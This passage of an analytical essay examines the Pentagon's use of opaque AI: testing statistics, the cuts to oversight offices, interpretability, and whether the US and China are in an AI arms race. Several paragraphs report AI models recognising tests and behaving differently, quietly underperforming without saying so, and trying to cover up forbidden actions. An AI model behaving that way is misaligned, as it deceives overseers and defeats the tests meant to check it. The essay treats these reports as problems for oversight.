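Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because since 2018 it has overturned three major rulings that favoured the executive. The court does not appear to have decided by early December.

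For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it, while other parts of the government can still use Claude. Anthropic might not get its contracts back even if it wins the case, because Trump's June memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with companies that limit what the military can do with their AI.

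## Can testing make up for not understanding how a system works?

A contract can settle what the Pentagon may do with a model, but the Pentagon needs tests to find out how the model behaves. A defender of opaque AI could argue that good tests are enough, even if no one understands how the model works. People rely on many things they can't explain, because those things have worked before.

### The argument from medicine

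Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise moods for at least half a century and still aren't certain how it works.

Doctors have also relied on explanations that turned out to be wrong. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed lung cancer more often than the comparison group, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

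An explanation is only as reliable as the theory behind it. An engineer can reliably explain why a bridge will stand because the physics of bridges is nearly complete. Knowledge of disease has large gaps, so a careful trial is often more reliable than an explanation. A hospital that rejected an accurate diagnostic program because nobody could explain it, and used a less accurate one instead, would miss illnesses it could have treated.

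Armies already rely on testing in this way when they use dogs to find explosives. Nobody can explain exactly how a dog recognises explosives, but a handler can hide samples and count how many the dog finds and how often it reacts to an empty box. If the dog does well on these tests, soldiers will follow it down a road.

Defenders of the medical argument would use an opaque program only for the task on which trials had shown it to be accurate. They would test it on data from several settings, compare it with the care patients would otherwise get, and keep checking it once hospitals were using it. The argument therefore supports opaque military AI only where an army has done equivalent tests.

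Some critics object that a patient's health depends on what the doctor does with the program's output. A less accurate program that explains its output could help patients more, if the explanations let doctors see when to ignore that output. This is a good reason to test the program and its user together, and such a test could favor either kind of program.

### Verification and validation

A system can pass verification, because it meets its specification, and still fail validation, because it doesn't serve its purpose in actual use.

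Suppose an army trains a program on old records to predict which supply convoys will lose trucks. The army requires 90% accuracy on records not used in training, and the program achieves 93%. It rates convoys on the most dangerous road as safe because they have always had heavy escorts and rarely lose a truck. These predictions are correct as long as the escorts stay. But a commander who used them to decide which escorts to withdraw would expose the convoys that most need protection.

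Medical researchers met this problem in a network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital could have used the network to forecast deaths, but not to decide who needed intensive care.

More tests on old records would not reveal the convoy problem, because the program's ratings match those records. A field trial would reveal it, but some trucks would be lost. An officer who could see why the program rated the road safe might spot the problem without losing any. So even a program with an excellent score can be safer to use if someone can explain it.

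Khlaaf and West argue that general benchmarks, such as sets of puzzles, can't validate a language model for military work. They note that aviation regulators approve each aircraft design against rules for that type of aircraft, and that there is no general test for vehicles. A general benchmark can still rule a model out. An army shouldn't let a model that fails at arithmetic plan its fuel supplies, but a model that is good at arithmetic could still plan them badly.

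The Pentagon's manual for testing AI requires the government's test data to be independent of the contractor's training data, according to Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (2026), written for the Naval Postgraduate School. Shaya's radar experiments show why this may not be enough. The test images were separate from the training images but showed the same ground. Testers also need data from other places and seasons.

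Pentagon testers are moving towards the "assurance case", a structured argument, backed by test evidence, that a system is trustworthy enough for a specific range of uses. Courtney points out that the Army, Navy and Air Force each decide how much evidence is enough. If the Air Force certified a program that predicts faults in aircraft engines, and the Navy wanted to adapt it for ships' turbines, the Navy's testers would not have to accept the Air Force's evidence or even read it. They would have good reason to run some new tests, since a ship's turbine is a different machine. But good tests are expensive, so ignoring the Air Force's results would be wasteful.

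### How many tests does it take?

Engineers often set a numerical target for equipment that protects people. Khlaaf and West give the example of safety integrity levels, which limit how often a safeguard may fail when someone needs it. The limits range from 1% to 10% of such cases at level 1, the lowest, to 0.001% to 0.01% at level 4, the highest.

To meet a target, engineers need to know how many tests would demonstrate it. Suppose a safeguard fails with probability *p* each time, independently of the other times. It then passes *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If this probability is below 5%, a run of *n* clean tests would be surprising, so the highest failure rate that is still plausible after such a run is the one that solves

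(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, a result statisticians call the rule of three. Here, 95% confidence means that any higher rate would have produced at least one failure in those tests more than 95% of the time.

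The table applies the rule to a program that is supposed to block strikes on schools and hospitals. It assumes an air campaign in which planners mistakenly propose such a strike 130 times, or once for every 100 of the 13,000 strikes on Iran:

| Safety integrity level | Highest failure rate allowed | Clean tests needed to show it | Mistaken strikes let through at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30 | 13 |
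| 2 | 1% | 300 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3,000 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 30,000 | 0.013 |

To show that the program meets level 4, testers need 30,000 tests if it never fails and about 47,000 if it fails once. Khlaaf and West leave it to elected representatives and regulators to decide which level a military system should meet, because that choice determines how many deaths a country accepts.

Some armies could afford this many tests. A guided FPV drone costs roughly $600 a flight, so 30,000 flights would cost $18 million. Ukraine launches so many drones that it could collect the evidence from ordinary combat, if its crews recorded every flight. Rarely used systems are much harder to judge. The Patriot crews of 2003 engaged nine ballistic missiles and probably stopped them all, but even nine successes would show only that the failure rate was below about 28%.

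Understanding how a system works reduces the number of tests it needs. Engineers can check a new bridge with a few measurements because they know which loads matter and can calculate the rest. With a neural network, nobody knows how far a result extends beyond the cases tested, so testers have to cover many more cases.

A safeguard that engineers understand can also reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose a drone's network steers towards the wrong place in 1% of flights, and a simple circuit that stops the drone exploding outside a marked area also fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both occur in 0.01% of flights. Testers could show a failure rate below 1% for each part with 300 failure-free tests, or 600 in all. They would still have to check for a shared cause, such as jamming that makes both parts fail.

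### When do old tests stop counting?

The rule of three only works if the tests are independent. The 1,000 drones in the earlier example share a model with a fault that appears in a certain haze, on 1% of days. If they all fly once a day for 30 days, there is a 74% chance that none of the 30,000 flights shows the fault. The rule would then put the failure rate below 0.01%, although the true average is 1%. Because all the drones meet the haze on the same days, the army has run only 30 independent tests, one for each day, and can only conclude that the fault appears on fewer than about 10% of days.

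The system also has to stay the same for test results to remain valid. A new version of a language model has new weights, and nobody can read them to find out what has changed. To show that a model updated every month fails less than once in 10,000 uses, testers would have to run 1,000 tests a day without a failure, and they would finish only when the next version arrived.

Successive models from one company have a lot in common, so some of the old evidence carries over, but it is hard to say how much. If 12 monthly updates in a row have caused no serious problem, the same calculation shows only that fewer than about 22% of updates cause one.

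Hegseth's order asks for arrangements that make the newest AI models available within 30 days, but the military's security checks tend to take longer. Courtney reports that the services usually need three to six months or more to authorise software for their networks, and War on the Rocks says that a single authorisation can take 12 to 18 months. The board that Hegseth created to remove barriers can waive some of these requirements, but the military would then lack the evidence that the checks provide. A less risky approach would be to use the newest model for drafting and keep an older, well-tested one for work where mistakes could do serious harm. The order asks for the newest models to be available, and it doesn't seem to forbid using older ones as well.

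An enemy can also make old tests irrelevant by looking for the conditions in which the system does worst, which may not be among those the testers expected and sampled. KataGo's superhuman results against ordinary opponents did not predict how it would do against a program trained to beat it.

Antibiotics have a milder version of this problem, because they stop working as bacteria evolve resistance. Bacteria evolve blindly, but an enemy can study a weapon and change tactics within days. Doctors cope by testing samples from current patients, and an army could similarly test its classifiers every week on new images from the front.

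### Can the Pentagon test what it buys?

The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation independently checks whether the Pentagon's weapons work as intended before troops depend on them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian posts from 126 to 30. At the time, 106 of the 126 posts were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year by removing work he considered redundant. By September 2025 the office was back up to 45 posts.

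The Government Accountability Office (GAO) studied the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 2026). The testing office had 173 programmes on its oversight list in 2025. Its staff told GAO that they now had more programmes to follow, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. They thought this made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented faults. A work stoppage on a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

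The list had contained 265 programmes a year earlier, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). That is about 2.5 programmes per civilian employee before the cuts and 3.8 afterwards, although these staff numbers include administrators and leave out military personnel. The office dropped some programmes for good reasons, such as finished tests or cancelled weapons.

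GAO did not identify any case in which the cuts let a weapon reach troops with a hidden fault. The staff who warned of the danger also have an interest in protecting their jobs. But Military Times reports specific gaps in expertise on electronic warfare, which includes the jamming that AI guidance is supposed to overcome. The office also closed the directorate that covered emerging technologies.

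The office now has no oversight of many new weapons. By February 2026 it oversaw 15 of the roughly 110 projects on one of the Pentagon's fast tracks for new weapons. Staff feared that the services could use the fast track to avoid tests that the law requires.

Hegseth has defended his approach by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Acquisition risk is the danger of spending money on a weapon that turns out to be bad. The trade is reasonable if the weapon fails on a test range, because the Pentagon loses only money. But if nobody tests the weapon properly, the troops discover the fault in combat, and operational risk goes up too.

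Advocates of speed can fairly reply that the old tests needed reform. In December 2025 GAO itself recommended changes to the Pentagon's testing policies, including repeated rounds of testing during development and continuous feedback from users. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations. Repeated tests would suit AI well, since a model can change several times before a traditional test programme finishes, but they would also need more testers.

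### The office for responsible AI

A second GAO report, from October 2026, covers the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which helps project teams follow principles such as verification and monitoring. Only three of its ten posts were filled in February, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were unfinished in April, according to Military Times. A council that the division runs to share solutions among the services did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the Pentagon said more collaboration might have eased problems they had in those months.

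The number of unfinished tasks is a weak measure of safety, because a task could be anything from a training course to a method for catching dangerous errors. The empty posts are more worrying. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill them while their office was being reorganised, although the Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendation to address the shortage.

The same report contains GAO's survey of ten AI projects. Six of the teams had found operational risks, but their projects aren't necessarily worse than the other four. A team that looks for risks will usually find some, and the other teams may not have looked as hard. Three officials didn't know whether anyone would monitor their system, which is a clearer problem because a system can't build up a track record without monitoring.

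Four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, KJZZ reports. But the principles are in a memorandum that doesn't have the force of a rule. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* notes that most of the officials had at least begun to apply them.

War on the Rocks concludes that no part of the Pentagon can independently evaluate language models on the scale it needs. The operational test office hasn't adapted its methods to models that change every few months, and the Responsible AI Division lost staff just as it was developing clearer tests. President Trump's June memorandum called for assurance but didn't assign it to an office or fund it.

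### Demonstrations, a test harness and a Senate bill

Hegseth's seven pace-setting projects were due to give their first demonstrations in July 2026. War on the Rocks reports that the Pentagon missed the deadline and has said nothing about their status. Removing barriers has not been enough to keep the projects on schedule, and the public still has no evidence that the strategy is producing useful systems. The delay doesn't show that the projects are failing, because large software projects often run late.

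The Pentagon has also asked industry for better tests. In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, requested a "harness", software that could run the same tests on any supplier's model. According to the journalist Michael Peck, the harness would assess new models on military tasks as they come out, launch automated attacks on them, and simulate broken networks and other stresses of war. It would also compare people working alone, AI working alone, and the two together.

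This is a good design, and a working version would make the 30-day rule much less risky. If experts wrote 3,000 realistic tasks, a computer could run every new model through them quickly, although the comparisons with people would take longer. The experts would have to keep the tasks secret and replace them regularly, since a model trained on them would score too well. Even then, passing all 3,000 tasks would only rule out failure rates above one in 1,000, and only for tasks like those in the test.

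Congress may require suppliers to share more of what they know. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill proposed in October 2026 by Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat. It would cover companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million. They would have to report incidents such as the theft of model weights within 72 hours, and a serious weakness or worrying behaviour by a model within seven days. They would also have to confirm every 90 days that their information was still correct.

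Reports of this kind would give the Pentagon a longer record than its own use provides, because suppliers see how a model behaves across many customers. An army would want to know, for example, if a model did worse work on some tasks and its responses didn't mention this, as OpenAI found with GPT-6 Astra. But a supplier can only report what it notices, and OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed that problem. The seven days also start only when the company finds that the issue is "material", so a slow decision could delay the report.

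### Why do military failures stay hidden?

Bad drugs are discovered partly because patients complain, regulators collect reports of side effects and courts hear lawsuits. Sullivan argues that armed forces lack most of these checks, because other people suffer the consequences of their mistakes and secrecy keeps outsiders from finding out.

When a company adopts a faulty AI system, it usually loses customers or gets sued. A doctor can be liable for harm caused by an AI tool that isn't yet part of standard practice, which is one reason hospitals adopt such tools slowly. When a military system fails, taxpayers lose the money and civilians near the target may be killed, while the office that bought the system loses much less.

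Sullivan's financial example is not very convincing. In 2025 the Pentagon signed separate contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, which he presents as a sign that it will absorb losses no business would accept. Signing with all four could equally be a sensible way to find out which model works best, and it makes the Pentagon less dependent on any one company.

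He is more persuasive about incentives inside the military. Under Hegseth's strategy, officials review the funding of any exercise that doesn't make meaningful use of AI. A commander who leaves out a system because it keeps failing might therefore have to defend the exercise's budget. This gives commanders a reason to keep using the system and say little about its faults.

Classification keeps the evidence from independent researchers. If someone sues, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to withhold evidence whose disclosure would harm national security, and judges tend to defer to officials on such matters.

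However, militaries sometimes suffer from the failures of their own systems. The Patriot shootings of 2003 killed British and American airmen, and both countries published findings. Ukraine's security service stopped using Anduril's Altius drones after they failed its own soldiers. An army has strong reasons to correct faults that endanger its own side. Its records are likely to be least reliable when the victims are foreign civilians, and the Pentagon has still not published its findings on the school in Minab.

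Secrecy also doesn't have to stop the government from correcting failures, because testers with security clearances can examine classified ones. The operational test office could do this, but GAO found that the office had lost some of its secure workspace, which made classified programmes harder to oversee.

Unrecorded failures make a system look more reliable than it is. Suppose an army records only one in ten of its mistaken strikes. If it records no mistakes in *n* strikes, the upper limit on its error rate is then 30/*n* instead of 3/*n*. After 13,000 strikes with no recorded mistakes, it could still have made up to about 30. To show an error rate below one in 10,000, it would need 300,000 strikes with no recorded mistakes.

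### How far can interpretability help?

Interpretability research can reduce the number of tests needed by suggesting where to look. Suppose a network gets one image in 10,000 wrong, always because of an unusual shadow, and gets half of the images with that shadow wrong. Testers who chose images at random would need about 30,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. If interpretability research led them to suspect the shadow, they would need only five images that contained it for a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵).

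Understanding how a system works can also show whether a test is fair. A drug behaves the same way whether or not it is in a trial, but a language model may recognise a test and act differently. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method can reveal when a model has recognised a test, as it did with Claude Opus 4.6. If a model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested, even 30,000 tests without a failure could be poor evidence of how it will behave in a war.

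Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the method to AI agents and had them investigate a model that researchers had deliberately made to misbehave. These agents did better than agents without the method, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. This is promising for armies, which rarely see that data.

Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities in December 2026, which suggests how much to expect from this research. Lindsey writes that the team has moved away from seeking full explanations and now concentrates on catching unwanted behaviour and finding its causes. That work has become more urgent because Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

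Lindsey does not consider the new tools reliable enough to be the main defence. An army that buys a language model in the next year or two should therefore expect useful clues about the model's behaviour, but probably not a complete explanation.

Interpretability tools need testing too. A tool that reports no problem may have missed one, and testers can only learn how often this happens by trying the tool on models with known faults, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did. Thirty successes in a row would show that it misses fewer than about 10% of faults of the kinds the testers planted, but an enemy might plant a different kind.

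The Pentagon would also need access to a model's internal values, which the supplier of a closed model controls. It could require this access in its contracts, or start with open models, for which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained versions of their tool. Either way, it would need specialists to use the tools and check the results, and in February its Responsible AI Division had seven empty posts.

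## Is there an AI arms race, and could a lead in it last?

Hegseth's case for speed assumes that the United States is in a race and that leading it is worth the risk of using AI that nobody fully understands. Scholars have a fairly precise test for whether countries are in an arms race. Whether leading is worth the risk depends on how long a lead lasts and what an army can do with it.

### Wallace's definition of an arms race

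In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace defined an arms race as two or more countries increasing their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, in response to each other rather than for domestic reasons. The countries must be roughly equal in strength, and each must base its defence policy heavily on the other's. Wallace put normal growth in military spending at 4% to 5% a year after inflation, and growth during an arms race at above 10%, which can reach 20% to 25%. The standard examples are the race between Britain and Germany to build battleships before 1914 and the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union.

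Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, applied this test to AI in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He accepted that the United States and China were comparable rivals, but found the spending far too low for an arms race. Bloomberg Government had identified about $5 billion for AI research in the Pentagon's 2020 budget, or 0.7% of the total. Scharre also argued that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, so nobody can count it the way they count missiles.

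### Do the newest budgets meet the definition?

The figures for 2025 and earlier come from SIPRI (2026), a Swedish institute that tracks military spending. The yearly averages are calculated from its totals for the decade.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Change in 2025, after inflation | −7.5% | +7.4% |
| Average yearly growth, 2016 to 2025, after inflation | 1.2% | 5.5% |
| Military share of the economy in 2016 and 2025 | 3.4% and 3.1% | 1.7% and 1.7% |
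| Newest budget, before inflation | +44% (requested for 2027) | +7% (proposed for 2026) |

The United States and China were not in an arms race in 2025 by Wallace's definition. American spending fell mainly because Congress approved no new package of military aid for Ukraine that year, and SIPRI counts such aid as American spending. China's increase was its largest in a decade, but its military spending is still the same share of its economy as in 2016. Rivals in an arms race usually spend a growing share of their income on their militaries, and neither country did.

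Germany's spending rose by 24% and Poland's by 23%, some of the fastest growth among the large spenders. Russia's war in Ukraine explains these increases much better than AI does.

The American request for 2027 looks more like an arms race. The White House's *Department of War*, the defence chapter of the budget, requests $1.5 trillion. But $350 billion of this was supposed to come through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass spending by a simple majority. On 5 December 2026 the budget director, Russell Vought, acknowledged that this route probably won't work and said the White House would try "different vehicles", according to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*. Without the $350 billion, the Pentagon's budget would grow by about 10% before inflation, which puts its growth after inflation below Wallace's threshold. The Senate Appropriations Committee's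 *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* describes its nearly $1.1 trillion as the largest regular defence budget in American history, adjusted for inflation. Yet that is only 3.22% of the economy, well below the Cold War average.

Even a 44% increase would not be an arms race by itself, because Wallace's definition requires at least two countries to speed up their military spending together. China Daily's *China proposes 7% increase in defense budget for 2026* reports that China's planned increase is the smallest since 2021. SIPRI thinks China spends more than its official budget, but SIPRI's estimates also show growth below 10%. A huge American increase might provoke a Chinese one, which would appear in China's budgets over the next few years.

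Spending on AI could grow abnormally even if total spending did not. MeriTalk reports that the 2027 request includes $58.5 billion for AI and for command networks that link the services. That is about 4% of the total, compared with Scharre's 0.7% for 2020, although the two figures don't cover quite the same things. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* explains that $46 billion of the request, for government-owned AI infrastructure, is in the reconciliation package. If Congress doesn't supply that money in another way, $12.5 billion remains, about 1.1% of a $1.1 trillion budget.

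The Pentagon's group for autonomous warfare faces a similar gap. It started in late 2025 with $225 million, and the White House requested $54.6 billion for it for 2027, according to Trimble in *Debrief*. In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* offered an extra $3 billion in the regular budget. The administration wants funding to grow on the scale of an arms race in AI and drones, but Congress has so far offered much less.

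Wallace's definition is still a poor way to detect a race in AI. If AI is 1% of a defence budget, a country can double its AI spending while total spending grows by only 1%. Armies also use models that companies develop with private money. Scharre argued in 2021 that most private investment isn't in weapons, so counting it would make the contest look even less like an *arms* race. That argument is weaker now that the Pentagon puts the same privately funded models on its secret networks. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, describes the contest as an industrial competition for computing power, chip factories and talent.

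Scharre does think the countries are competing. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in October 2025, he called it an "adoption competition", in which both militaries can get roughly the same technology and the advantage goes to whichever finds better ways to use it.

### Who says that there is a race?

In *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, and Stephen Cave examined how talk of an AI race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction* argues against a more specific belief, that America and China are racing towards AI so powerful that the winner would dominate the loser. He calls the belief dangerous because it misdescribes China and because acting on it could make it come true.

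One of his co-authors sets out the evidence in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. China's main national plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, focuses on spreading AI through industry. It doesn't mention superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. China's latest five-year plan says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government also hasn't gathered the country's computing power into one project, which a serious state effort to build AGI would probably require.

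The article also describes who gains from the belief in a race with China. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. Companies later cited the race to oppose a California bill that would have required safety tests, and to argue for larger military contracts.

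A company can profit from a true claim, so these motives don't show that the claim is false. The evidence about China's plans is stronger, but it also has limits. A secret programme would not appear in a published plan. The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, say they want to build AGI. China may also emphasise practical uses because it lacks the chips to compete on scale, in which case its aims could change if it got more of them. The public record supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that the Chinese government has not organised a race to superintelligence, but it doesn't show that China would stay out of one.

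American officials could help to start that race. On the day Vought spoke, Hegseth urged Congress to help American companies "leapfrog in superintelligence or risk peril", as reported in Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*. A Chinese official who reads that has a new reason to want a superintelligence project, regardless of what is in the AI+ Initiative. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* describes a 2026 collection of essays from Cambridge that makes this argument more generally. Its contributors think the accuracy of the idea of a race matters less than its potential to cause one.

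### Doubts among Chinese military writers

Sam Bresnick, one of the researchers who studied the PLA's requests for bids, reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and war for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). The writers expected AI to be central to future wars, but many doubted that China's armed forces were ready for it. They worried about scarce combat data, vulnerable networks, inadequate testing, and whether commanders could trust systems whose reasoning they couldn't follow. These worries contrast with the assumption, sometimes made by American advocates of speed, that China will field AI without hesitation.

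Scharre heard similar doubts when he spoke to serving and former Chinese officers. They wanted AI, but they expected it to make mistakes and wanted people to keep control of it. Some people in Washington, however, told him that China would automate more willingly because its leaders don't trust their own soldiers.

This evidence has weaknesses. Most of the articles Bresnick studied predate today's models, and authors seeking laboratory funding have a reason to stress unsolved problems. Officers who meet foreign experts may also be more cautious than those who run programmes. Scharre himself fears that the PLA will take more risks than the Americans because it feels behind, or because Xi Jinping orders it to deploy something and nobody dares to mention the failure rate. Despite its doubts, the PLA has requested AI tools on deadlines of a few months.

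The doubts weaken one argument for rushing. If the PLA also struggles with opaque AI, its systems may take longer to become dangerous than their announcement dates suggest, which would give the United States more time to test its own.

### Three meanings of winning

Participants in this debate use "winning" for at least three different results.

A temporary edge lets a country do something useful before its rival can respond. Hegseth's "speed wins" makes sense for this kind of edge, and so does a Ukrainian company's effort to release a new drone before the Russians adapt to the last one. An expert quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* warns that a three-month lead in models can disappear if the other side puts its models to use faster.

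A lasting advantage in AI means staying ahead for years. President Trump seeks an "enduring" advantage in his June memorandum, and the White House promises in its budget to "sustain and maintain" America's dominance in AI. The think tank CNAS (2025) also wants a lasting advantage, but compares the contest to a marathon and expects the country that spreads AI most widely to win.

The race to superintelligence is a race for decisive strategic advantage, the power to impose one's will on every rival. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* traces the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects AGI to provide "a decisive and overwhelming military advantage", as quoted in Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*. *The Manhattan Trap* makes the same assumption but concludes that racing is too dangerous.

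| Meaning | What the leader needs | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary edge | A lead that lasts longer than the enemy takes to adapt | Hegseth, The Cipher Brief, Ukrainian drone companies |
| Lasting superiority | Rivals that catch up slowly, or a lead that the country keeps renewing | The White House, CNAS |
| Decisive strategic advantage | A lead that grows so large that rivals can't resist or retaliate | Aschenbrenner, *The Manhattan Trap* |

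Much of the disagreement comes from switching between these meanings. Two critics writing for Lawfare object that the race has no finish line and that knowledge of AI leaks quickly. This is a good argument against lasting superiority, but a temporary lead could still help a commander who needs to break into an enemy network next week. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race for decisive advantage a "fiction", and he could be right even if the two armies compete hard over drones. An advocate of speed makes the opposite mistake by citing a clever new drone as evidence that America could dominate the world with AI.

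A country could also keep a small lead indefinitely, for example by always staying three months ahead. Whether that lead mattered would depend on how much AI improves in three months and how soon each army could use the improvement.

### HMS Dreadnought and the atomic bomb

HMS Dreadnought joined the Royal Navy in December 1906. It carried ten heavy guns, where earlier battleships usually had four, and its steam turbines made it faster than any of them. It made every older battleship second-rate. Britain owned more of those than any other country, so the lead its navy had built over decades shrank to a single ship. Germany's first comparable battleship, the Nassau, entered service in October 1909, less than three years later.

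Britain still had more of the new battleships than Germany when war broke out in 1914. Both sides had the technology by then, and Britain kept its lead by paying for more ships.

The Dreadnought is a warning to a country with a large existing force. The United States has the world's most powerful fleet of aircraft carriers, and if cheap AI-guided drones make carriers too vulnerable to use, it will lose more than any other country. Scharre (2026) argued in June that the United States will not have the kind of advantage in drones and AI that it once had in stealth and precision weapons, and that both drones and AI help smaller states. But Britain could not have saved its old ships by refusing to build the new ones, because the United States and Japan were already working on similar designs. Building first at least gave Britain a three-year start.

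The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted about four years, from the first test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test in August 1949. Spies had given Soviet scientists the design of an American bomb, which saved them time. Few countries have had such a clear technological lead over a rival. Yet during those years the Soviet Union tightened its control of eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year. The United States had few bombs at first, could not be sure they would stop the Soviet army, and was reluctant to use them again. The monopoly may have deterred a larger attack, but it didn't let the United States impose its will.

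Believers in decisive advantage would reply that a bomb can't design better bombs, find the enemy's missiles or invent a defence against them, whereas a superintelligence might do all of these within months. If it could, the history of the 1940s would be a poor guide. But the leading country would still have to turn its lead into usable military power before rivals copied it, stole it or attacked, and the United States did not manage this in the four years when it alone had the bomb.

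### How hard is AI to copy?

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that copying advanced weapons has become much harder since the early 1900s. They compare Germany's quick response to the British battleship Dreadnought with China's long effort to match the American F-22 stealth fighter. China had money, access to global industry and stolen data, but its nearest equivalent, the J-20, entered service in 2017, more than 11 years after the F-22. Modern weapons contain so many interdependent parts that a small change in one can cause problems in others. Engineers learn to solve these problems by building earlier versions. Much of that knowledge is in their habits and organisations, so it can't be stolen along with the plans.

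AI models have spread much faster than stealth fighters. Open-weight models are those whose weights anyone can download. In early December 2026, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from the research group Epoch AI, had put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. oiip's *The Great AI Game* describes the same pattern and points out that it keeps very good AI within reach of middle-sized countries.

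These gaps probably understate the American lead somewhat, because both comparisons leave out models that the leading companies have built but not released. The larger gap in cybersecurity also suggests that the lead in a field that matters to armies can be bigger than overall scores indicate. Even so, a gap of half a year or a little more is far shorter than the 11 years between the fighters.

One reason for the short gaps is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of doing this on an industrial scale. Reuters reported in November that an American official considered distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

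Distillation gets around much of the difficulty that Gilli and Gilli describe. The copier doesn't need to know how the original developers solved their problems, because the model's answers partly reveal the solutions. Neither company has to understand the model, so opacity is no obstacle either. But a developer who learns mainly from a rival model's answers will tend to stay a little behind that rival. Distillation therefore shortens a lead without reversing it, and it only works on models that outsiders can question. Scharre says the leading laboratories could one day guard their methods as closely as drug companies do. A laboratory that kept its best model for itself and the army would give rivals much less to copy.

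Gilli and Gilli's theory fits chips far better than it fits models. A finished model is a file that a thief could copy in hours. Making the most advanced chips takes decades of experience and machines that only a few companies can build. Scharre considers computing power America's clearest advantage, though the most advanced chips come from Taiwan, about 100 miles from the Chinese coast. An American lead in models alone probably won't last long, but the country could stay ahead for years in the means to train and run them.

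### What could make a lead grow?

The United States tries to preserve its advantage in computing by restricting chip sales. Chinese companies got around some of these controls by renting American chips in foreign data centres. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese AI company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to rented American chips abroad.

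Suppose a Chinese model is three months behind its rivals when it is released. If its successor comes out six months later, the gap will have grown to nine months by then, with an average of six. If the successor takes a year, the gap will grow to 15 months, with an average of nine. So controls that doubled the time between releases could make the average gap 50% longer, even if each new Chinese model were still only three months behind at release.

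The controls might have less effect than this. Scharre says enforcement has been somewhat leaky and the Trump administration has moved towards selling some of the chips to China. Others in Washington, including David Sacks, an investor who became Trump's AI adviser, think it is better for China to depend on American chips than to have a strong reason to build its own.

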